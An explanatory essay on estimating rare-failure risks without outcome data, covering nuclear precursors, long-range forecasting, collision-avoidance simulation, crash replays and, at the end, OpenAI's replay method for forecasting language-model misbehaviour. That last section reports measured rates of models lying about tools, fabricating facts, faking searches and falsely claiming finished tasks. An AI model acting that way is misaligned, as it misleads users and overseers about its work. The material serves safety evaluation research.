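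Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, defines a precursor as an event with a score of at least one in a million. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors, according to Hunter (2025) in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. These numbers were close to historical lows. An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 precursors over a decade. It dated the last "significant" one, with a score of at least one in 1,000, to 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had several degraded conditions at once.

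The record contains far more events than a list of accidents would, and it helps engineers find weak points. As a test of safety, though, it is partly circular, because each score comes from the risk model that an evaluator would like to check. In the storm example, the analyst assumed that the second generator's chance of failing was still 2% after the first had failed. If both use the same contaminated fuel, that chance might be 20%, and the score for the same event would be ten times as high. An accident route missing from the model adds nothing to any score, and its absence may lead analysts to screen out the event that would have revealed it.

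The absence of accidents cannot correct such errors either. If all 138 precursors had a score of one in 100,000, the expected number of accidents would be 0.0014. If the model understated every score by a factor of 100, the expected number would be 0.14, and there would still be an 87% chance of no accident.

Engineers can use precursors to test some parts of the model. If it gives generators a 2% failure rate and 10% of them fail when needed, engineers will soon notice. They can also count how often plants lose outside power. But the way the model combines these parts remains untested, especially its treatment of failures with a shared cause. An AI developer could also collect near misses, but it has no comparable model for estimating how likely each one was to lead to severe harm.

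### Forecasts that take decades to score

When engineers have no risk model, organisations may ask experts for a probability. An expert's track record would show how far to trust the estimate, but few track records cover long periods. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how hard it can be to judge even the precise ones. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but for many others, the agency that published the relevant figures may no longer collect them.

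An unusual exception began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about nuclear weapons again, and also about changes to national borders. The last answers became available in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report the Brier scores, where lower is better:

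| Question and period | Always forecasting the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from what happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997, so the base-rate forecast is hard to beat. The nuclear experts still clearly beat it over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to the border forecasts, and their accuracy fell faster with time.

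Some long-range forecasts have contained real information, but it is less clear how much weight the experts' lead deserves. The researchers tested that lead on 126 combinations of country, survey and period and found it highly significant. However, only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, so the comparison rests on very few separate events. They also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions.

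In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war in those ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average score of 0.85 over the 10-year and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts (lower scores are better). The experts may have scored better because they understood the risk better or because the world was lucky.

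### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. This is impractical when the questions take 25 years to settle. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a test that needs no outcomes. They divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and score each person on how close their forecast comes to the other group's median forecast.

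A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to forecast honestly, because her best guess about their answer is the answer that careful research would give. But the forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and all three expect it to give the same answer whoever does it, they can win only by answering 500 million.

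In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different scoring methods for questions whose answers would become known. People scored against another group's forecasts were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both were more accurate than people scored against neither. In the second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The estimates converged, which gave officials a ranking they could have used at the time.

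The first study is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about how the method performs on questions about the next century, where forecasters have no earlier results to learn from and both groups may share the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the median is 5%, she receives a penalty of (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225, for saying 20% and none for saying 5%. The score measures how well she predicts informed opinion, so she is penalized for an accurate forecast when informed opinion is wrong.

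Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be badly biased, but those records come from questions that settled quickly. They also consider private information, which a forecaster should ignore if nobody in the other group has it. They suggest using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A secret known to a few employees of one company would not spread so easily. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a later paper by Karger, Tetlock and others, recommends such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

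### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator can also test one person's forecasts against the rules of probability. If a reviewer gives a deployment a 2% chance of a severe incident by June and a 1% chance by December, at least one number is wrong, because any incident by June is also an incident by December. Somebody who gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 in either case.

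Cumulative risk is a useful test for long-range forecasts. If an event has a chance *f* in each of *T* independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes 63% over a century, and a 10% chance in five years becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that the forecasts they had collected differed from this formula by an average of eight percentage points. Most people who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years gave chances that were too low for the later periods, as if they had stayed too close to their first answer.

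A gap of this kind is not always an error. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% within five years, 12% within ten and 15% within 25 is being consistent, but these figures imply a risk of only about 2% in the second five years, down from 10% in the first. The forecaster may have a reason to expect such a sharp fall, and an evaluator can ask for it.

Years before any outcome arrives, contradictions between forecasts can show that something is wrong. But consistency doesn't show that the forecasts are right, since a reviewer who gave every deployment a 0% chance of an incident would be perfectly consistent. How well consistency predicts accuracy is also uncertain. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the nuclear experts were both more accurate and closest to the formula, but in their regression, expertise was not significantly related to the size of the gap from the formula (*p* = 0.31).

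### Rules that change before the verdict

The AI developer's managers choose new rules every year, but it takes three years after a year's deployments end for 90% of their incidents to surface. By the time the developer learns how well one year's rules worked, it will have used three more sets.

The early measures become outdated too. To build a surrogate index, the developer needs deployments whose severe incidents have mostly come to light. It would take almost three and a half years for 90% of a deployment's severe incidents to surface, so an index built in October 2026 would rest on deployments from about spring 2023 or earlier. To use it, the developer would have to assume that minor incidents predict severe ones in the latest models as they did in those older deployments.

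The delay does less harm if the developer records which check cleared or blocked each deployment. A yearly revision usually changes a few checks and leaves the others alone. A check that survives four revisions will have been applied to about 1,000 cleared deployments, and these records let the developer still use the older incidents to evaluate it. If the developer records only the final decision, each new set of rules starts with no history.

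## Can simulated events stand in for the outcomes that history lacks?

Kuchar and Drumm (2007) put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. By the sample-size formula used for the AI developer, showing that a new warning device halves that rate would take about 4.7 billion flight hours with the device and as many without it. Aviation authorities have to decide long before that many hours have been flown, so engineers test such devices on simulated encounters between aircraft.

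The device in most airliners is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when there is a risk of collision, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The logic that chooses the advisory is entirely code, so engineers can run it on as many encounters as they can generate.

### Generating encounters

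An *encounter model* is a program that produces random meetings between two aircraft, with roughly the mix of speeds, turns and climbs found in real traffic. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) that engineers could use recorded encounters instead if they had unlimited radar data. But near-collisions are too rare for that, and a flight test can try only a few situations.

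MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US aviation authority, fitted its model to nine months of American radar data. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) report in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* that the data covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. The first such model, from 1984, used radar from only 12 sites.

The program creates an encounter by drawing an altitude, a type of airspace, the two aircraft's speeds, the angle at which they approach, and how closely they would pass if nobody intervened. It then moves both aircraft forward in small steps for about a minute, drawing new rates of climb, turn and acceleration at each step with probabilities that depend on the current rates. A complete table of those probabilities would have hundreds of millions of entries, far more than the radar data could fill. Kochenderfer and colleagues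 reduced the number to thousands by letting each variable depend directly on only a few others. For instance, the next rate of climb depends on the current one, the altitude and the type of airspace.

This simplification allows the model to produce encounters that no radar has recorded, but it could also introduce errors. If two manoeuvres occur together more often than the simplified table implies, the model will generate that combination too rarely.

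The radar records also share a problem with the hospital alert. Aircraft already carry TCAS, so the records show fewer dangerous encounters than there would have been without it. Where the data showed that TCAS had issued an advisory, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, removed the advisory's effect from the recorded flight path before fitting its own model. The resulting paths are estimates of how the aircraft would have flown without the advisories, and every later result depends on them.

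### The risk ratio

Engineers run each generated encounter with and without the system and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The *risk ratio* compares the two counts:

risk ratio = P(near collision | encounter, with TCAS) / P(near collision | encounter, without TCAS)

In the American model, about 3,100 of every million encounters end in a near collision when neither aircraft has TCAS. When both have version 7.0 and both pilots obey it, about 50 do, which gives a risk ratio of 1.61%. Espindle and colleagues ran 500,000 encounters for each arrangement and compared version 7.0 with its replacement, version 7.1. They also give earlier results from a European model:

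| | Version 7.0, US traffic | Version 7.1, US traffic | Version 7.0, European traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots obey | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

The same TCAS software leaves more than twice as much risk in European traffic as in American traffic when one pilot ignores it. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to climbing and descending aircraft, whose future altitude is harder to predict. In the American encounters, 60% to 75% of aircraft were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. A risk ratio therefore applies to a system in a particular airspace, and it will change if the traffic changes.

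The ratio also depends on whether pilots follow the advisories. For version 7.0 in American encounters, it is 1.61% if the other pilot always complies and 9.85% if the other pilot never does. If the other pilot ignores the advisory in 40% of encounters, the ratio is 0.6 × 1.61% + 0.4 × 9.85%, or 4.9%, about three times the figure for full compliance.

Simulation can show the outcome of the same encounter under both choices, which no accident record can. Espindle and colleagues could therefore divide the remaining near collisions into those that TCAS failed to prevent and those that it caused. When one pilot ignored version 7.0, the ratio of 9.85% consisted of 5.36% that would have happened without TCAS and 4.49% that occurred only because of it.

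Running both versions on identical encounters also reveals small improvements, because chance variation in the encounters affects both equally. Most encounters ended with the same separation under both versions. When one pilot ignored the advisories and the two versions produced different separations, version 7.1 produced the larger one 91% of the time.

A near collision is still a surrogate outcome. The risk ratio for near collisions equals the ratio for actual collisions only if TCAS does not change the share of near collisions in which the aircraft hit each other.

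### Pilots who did the opposite

Version 7.0 had introduced a spoken advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. EUROCONTROL monitored real flights between 2001 and 2005 and found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots did the opposite, for example by climbing faster. The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates in the correct direction, so simulating millions more encounters with that pilot could not have revealed the confusion. Version 7.1 changed the words to "Level off, level off".

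Simulation revealed a different flaw in TCAS before a collision linked to it. TCAS can reverse an advisory, for example by telling a climbing pilot to descend, if the other aircraft does not behave as expected. In early 2000, European modelling showed that version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when it should. According to Espindle and colleagues, the flaw is believed to have been a factor in a near-collision between two airliners over Japan in January 2001 and a collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The corrected version was still under evaluation in 2009.

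Developers of later simulators have tried to represent people and sensors better. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues built one that varies sensor errors and pilots' responses, because existing validation methods reflected these uncertainties only to a limited extent. But modellers can include a pilot who misunderstands an instruction only if they have thought of that possibility or seen it happen.

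### Testing the successor

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes the TCAS logic as hand-crafted over many years and says the justification for some of its rules has been lost. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* explains that the engineers of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, instead represent uncertainties such as unresponsive pilots and sensor errors as probabilities, and a computer searches for the advisories that best meet the stated safety and operational aims.

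That search can overfit, as a search for trading rules can. A system optimised on modelled encounters may be tuned to the model's mistakes, and a test on the same model would score the resulting behaviour as a success. It is better to test the system on a separately fitted model. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used one based on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, although much of that model's structure came from the Lincoln Laboratory model.

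The generated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The version of ACAS X for airliners improved safety by 16% to 24% compared with TCAS 7.1 when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

EUROCONTROL's analysts focused on finding conditions in which the new system was worse, and they cautioned that finding none would not prove there were none, just as never having seen a black swan does not prove that none exist. They also had much less evidence about the half of the system that tracks other aircraft. The 30 billion hours tested the logic that chooses advisories, whereas engineers had tested the tracking software on only tens of thousands of hours of data. Two recent bugs in TCAS's tracking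 software had got through careful validation and took more than a year to detect and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS X throughout its working life.

### How to reach a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p*, and an engineer runs *n* independent simulations. She will see *np* failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*) when *p* is small. The relative error of her estimate of *p* is therefore about 1/√(*np*). To reduce it to 10%, she needs 100 failures, which for a one-in-a-million event means 100 million runs. At one second per run, that would take a single processor more than three years.

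*Importance sampling* reduces the number by generating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for having done so. The estimate is:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *Iᵢ* × *f*(*xᵢ*) / *g*(*xᵢ*)

*Iᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of scenario *xᵢ* in real operation, and *g*(*xᵢ*) is its probability in the test. The ratio is the same kind of weight that corrected the hospital's treatment records, except that here the engineer chooses *g*.

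Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a late turn towards the other aircraft, and the system fails in 1% of those, or one in a million encounters overall. The engineer runs 20,000 encounters and makes half of them late turns. Each late turn gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 100 of the 10,000 late turns fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. With 100 failures, the relative error is about 10%, as before, but she needs 5,000 times fewer runs.

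Suppose the system also fails whenever a certain sensor fault occurs, which happens in four of every million ordinary encounters. The true failure rate is then five in a million. The engineer does not know about the fault, and there is a 96% chance that it appears in none of her 10,000 ordinary encounters. In that case she will report a rate of one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. If the fault appears once, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, about 20 times the true rate. If she had tested only late turns, the fault would never have appeared, however many runs she made.

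*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends always drawing part of the test from ordinary operation. This precaution, called a *defensive mixture*, keeps every weight in the example at or below about 2 and makes the estimate correct on average. But it doesn't make an unknown failure easy to find. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary encounters without a failure show only that unknown failures are rarer than about three in 10,000. To claim a rate near one in a million, the engineer has to assume she already knows where almost all the failures are.

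Testers can support that assumption. DNV's method updates a statistical model after each test to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then runs the next tests near that boundary. Espindle and colleagues first simulated a million ordinary encounters. In the vast majority of those that ended in near collisions despite TCAS, the aircraft would have passed very close anyway. For the main study, they therefore set 95% of the encounters to pass within 500 feet horizontally, while still giving every other distance some chance.

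Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the same technique to driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car being tested. Most moments of driving carry no risk, so the researchers removed them from the training data to let the simulated drivers learn from the few that do. They then weighted the results to correct for how rarely real drivers behave that way. The team tried the method on test tracks, where a real car responded to simulated traffic, and reported that it made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

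At those rates, the 275 million miles once thought necessary to show that a car matches the human death rate would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. However, the shorter test estimates how often the car would crash in the modelled traffic, and the speed-up doesn't correct errors in the model.

### Replaying a crash with a different driver

An evaluator can also start from a real disaster and change one thing about it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. In some crashes they could replace either driver, so there were 91 simulations:

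| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a car programmed to obey speed limits and red lights will not start a crash by breaking them. The second row is more informative because the software had to react to somebody else's mistake, but a sober, attentive human driver might also have avoided many of those crashes. In a later study, published in 2022, Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and never looks away. The modelled driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes in the responding role, and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

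These studies supply outcomes that police records lack, but they start only from crashes that humans had, so they cannot include a crash that the software would cause and a human would avoid. The TCAS studies began with all kinds of encounters, so they did include near collisions caused by the system. These made up almost half of the remaining risk when one pilot ignored the advisories. Waymo's researchers would need data from ordinary driving to find crashes caused by the software, and the road mileage discussed earlier now provides that data.

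Investigators use the same approach after a single accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but could not issue the more urgent resolution advisory because TCAS withholds those at low altitude (NTSB, 2026).

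The investigators re-ran the accident with a system that also receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, and the first alert came 59 seconds before impact. They also found, Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*, that a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xr, would have given the crew about eight seconds to react instead of the roughly one second they had. The timing of an alert follows fairly directly from the recorded flight paths, but it is much less certain whether the crew would have found the helicopter in the dark and avoided it.

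### Disasters that could have happened

The risk analyst Gordon Woo extends this idea to events that did little or no harm. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), he points out that people usually imagine how a bad event could have gone better, and recommends searching for ways it could have gone worse. An analyst changes a real event's timing, location or course within plausible limits, looking for versions that would have been disastrous.

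The near collision over Japan shows what such a search can find. The two airliners carried more than 600 people, and no one died. In February 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, an analyst could have asked what would have happened if the planes had passed slightly closer. The analyst would then have had a major disaster and a specific cause to study, neither of which appeared in the record of fatal accidents.

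The probability of the altered versions is harder to estimate. The nuclear regulator gets its near-miss probabilities from a risk model of the plant, and an analyst altering the path of a storm needs a similar model of storms. Without one, the search gives a list of things to prepare for, and the length of that list depends partly on the analyst's imagination. A hundred altered versions of one storm also share whatever was unusual about that storm, so they cannot stand in for a hundred separate storms.

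Weather forecasters can simulate extremes that the historical record lacks because they already have models that generate whole seasons. Forecasting centres run these models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run produces weather that could have occurred but mostly didn't. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) pooled many simulated winters and searched them for extremes, a method they call UNSEEN.

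The winter of 2013–14 brought record rainfall and serious flooding to south-east England. The simulations showed that forecasters could have anticipated rain on that scale. They also gave a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the region's rainfall record, and a 34% chance that at least one of several regions in England and Wales would break its record. At 7% a year, the chance of a new record in the south-east within ten winters is about 52%. Nobody could have calculated that figure from the rainfall records, because they contained no such month.

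Before trusting the simulated extremes, the researchers checked that simulated rainfall matched the observations in average, variability and the shape of the distribution. Failing this check would rule a model out, but a model that passes could still be wrong about the extremes, for the same reason that two forecasts with very similar scores can have very different tails. The physical equations behind the model give some grounds for extrapolating, and forecasters test those equations against new weather every day.

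### Simulating how people will react

Companies and governments would like to test decisions on simulated people in the same way. *Augur*, a system developed at PayPal, attempts this with language models. It reads the documents describing a proposed change, generates a population of people it would affect, and simulates several rounds of posts and replies among them. It then recommends one of five actions: ship the change, revise it, delay it, limit it to certain groups, or go ahead with measures to reduce harm.

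Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, collected 50 real product and policy changes, ten for each action, and labelled each with its eventual outcome. They asked four language models to choose an action, once from the decision's title alone and once with the simulated reactions added. Before running the comparison, they decided to count the simulation as helpful if it raised accuracy by at least six percentage points on average and, for most of the models, corrected more answers than it spoiled.

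| Model | Title only | With simulation | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | 7 | 6 |

The average gain was 5.5 points, which Khedar and colleagues report as a null result under the study's own rule. They suggest, however, that the simulation helps most when a decision is hard for the model. There is little evidence for that pattern. GPT-5.2 accounts for nearly all of the gain. Across the other three models, the simulation corrected 17 answers and spoiled 16, although two of the three started out about as weak as GPT-5.2.

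Even GPT-5.2's improvement might come at least partly from extra facts about the proposal rather than from simulating people, because the simulation draws on the full documents, whereas the comparison gave the models only a title. A fairer test would provide the documents in both conditions. Leakage is also likely, because these were real episodes with public outcomes. Opus 4.8 chose the right one of five actions for 84% of the titles, but it may have memorized some of the cases. It had also helped the researchers label them.

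A separate test compared simulated reactions with real ones in 16 cases that had a usable record of public reaction. As scored by four language models, the simulation produced 67% to 90% of the concerns that the public raised, so it could help a team list likely complaints. It's less useful for forecasting the overall response, because it got the direction of public opinion right in 69% to 75% of the cases, and always predicting opposition would have been right in about 69%.

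Running all of Augur's stages in sequence gave even worse results. Three configurations scored 40%, 36% and 14%, where guessing would score 20%. They recommended reducing harm in 62% to 80% of cases, although that was the right answer in only 20%. Khedar and colleagues compared these runs with ones that skipped the earlier stages but also used different language models, so the drop in accuracy may have more than one cause. The configurations clearly recommended reducing harm too often, but an organisation could discover this only by comparing their answers with real outcomes.

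### Grading a decision on a fixed set of futures

Even with a good simulator, grading a decision by how it turns out in a single simulated future would make the grade depend on luck, as it did for the physicians in Baron and Hershey's experiments. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes grading each decision by its expected consequences across many futures. A separate team would write a fixed set of possible developments for each scenario, along with rules for what each action would lead to. Every AI system would face the same set, and the team would fix the grading rule before seeing any system's answers.

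Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to release a model. In 97% of the futures the team has written, release brings a benefit of 1, and in the other 3% it brings a loss of 20. Withholding the model is worth zero. The expected value of release is 0.97 − 0.60, or 0.37, so release counts as a good decision even if the harm occurs, which removes outcome bias. But if the team had put the chance of harm at 6%, the expected value would be 0.94 − 1.20, or −0.26, and the same decision would count as bad.

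The labels therefore depend on every assumption in the rules that produced them. Piran acknowledges this and would vary the assumptions to see which labels change, a sensible precaution when the true probabilities are unknown. The intended use is to test whether an AI system's scores for judgement on one group of scenarios predict the quality of its decisions on another. This test is only planned so far. If it succeeds, it will show that the scores predict how good the decisions are according to the written rules.

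### Checking the simulator

The main objection to all these methods is that an evaluator can check a simulator only against real outcomes, which are missing in the cases where she needs it most. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the result but doesn't show that the simulator is right.

A small chance that a simulator omits some way of failing can matter more than the failure rate it calculates. Suppose 100 million runs give a failure rate of one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a way of failing, as the standard pilot model omitted pilots who did the opposite, and that this would add one in 1,000 to the failure rate. The expected failure rate is then about 11 in a million, of which the simulation accounts for one. Ten times as many runs would barely change that figure, so the evaluator would do better to look for what the simulator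 might be missing.

Engineers can partly validate a simulator by checking it against events that are serious but not extremely rare. Espindle and colleagues' model predicted near collisions in 0.30% of encounters without TCAS, compared with an observed figure of about 0.26%. They traced the difference to how they set up each encounter, which allowed a manoeuvre before or after the planned closest point to bring the aircraft closer than intended. Engineers can also test components separately, as nuclear engineers do with emergency generators. Neither check shows how the components behave together in conditions that nobody has recorded.

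Comparisons may be more reliable than absolute rates, because an error that affects two systems equally partly cancels out. The American and European models differed by a factor of more than two in their estimates of the risk that remains with version 7.0 when a pilot ignores it, but both showed lower risk with version 7.1 in that situation. When both pilots obeyed, however, the European model had shown a slight increase in risk from one of the two changes that went into version 7.1. A comparison can also be wrong if one system depends more than the other on something the simulator misrepresents.

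Engineers can also keep collecting outcomes after approval and use them to correct the simulator. Monitoring revealed that some pilots climbed when told to slow their climb, and engineers could then include this behavior in later tests. This works well in aviation because aircraft record so much data and advisories are frequent, even though collisions are rare.

The AI developer could also simulate deployments, perhaps starting from recorded conversations. Its simulator would have to represent people who misuse a model or trust it too much, and Augur's results suggest that language models do not yet do this reliably. The developer has no equations for its users comparable to the equations of motion, which an aircraft engineer can test on every flight. With two severe incidents a year, it would learn very slowly whether its simulated incidents were realistic.

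## How well does replaying past conversations forecast a new AI model's misbehaviour?

In a *replay*, an evaluator gives a new model recorded situations to see what it does. OpenAI's version, *deployment simulation*, has an unreleased model write new replies in past conversations with real users, to forecast how often it will misbehave. Using real conversations means OpenAI has to guess much less about what users will write than if it simulated them from scratch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

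Replaying past conversations is used to forecast faulty replies, such as those containing made-up web search results. Faulty replies are far more common than severe incidents, and a grader can find them within weeks of a release, so these forecasts are almost as easy to test as a bank's VaR. But faulty replies are only a surrogate outcome for severe incidents.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

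The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions for grading each kind, and count how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
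5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the rates.

If 40 of 100,000 regenerated replies contain an invented search result, the forecast is 40 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 60 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts describe ordinary chat.

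The same graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, so a mistake they make consistently does not count as a forecasting error. If a grader misses half of all invented search results, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate.

### How close were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method tests each model on "challenging prompts", difficult real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases give 27 changes to forecast, and in 13 of them the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53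 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the challenging prompts. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the method predicted no change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right 9 times and the prompts 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

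The forecast rates also correlated with the actual ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. But any forecaster who knows which kinds of misbehaviour are always common and which are always rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

The same problem affects the typical error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, repeating the old rates would also have been wrong by a median factor of about 1.5. The simulation has to prove its worth on the behaviours that changed, and there it had some clear successes and some bad failures:

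| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate. A release committee that trusted the forecast would have thought the fault nearly fixed. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

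### The preregistered comparisons

The researchers registered two main comparisons in advance, testing whether the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's actual rates did, and better than estimates based on the challenging prompts. To turn prompt results into rates, they fitted a line to data from the three earlier models for each kind of content. A line fitted to only three points is a weak baseline. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

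They scored each forecast with a logarithmic rule, on which lower is better:

score = −[*q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

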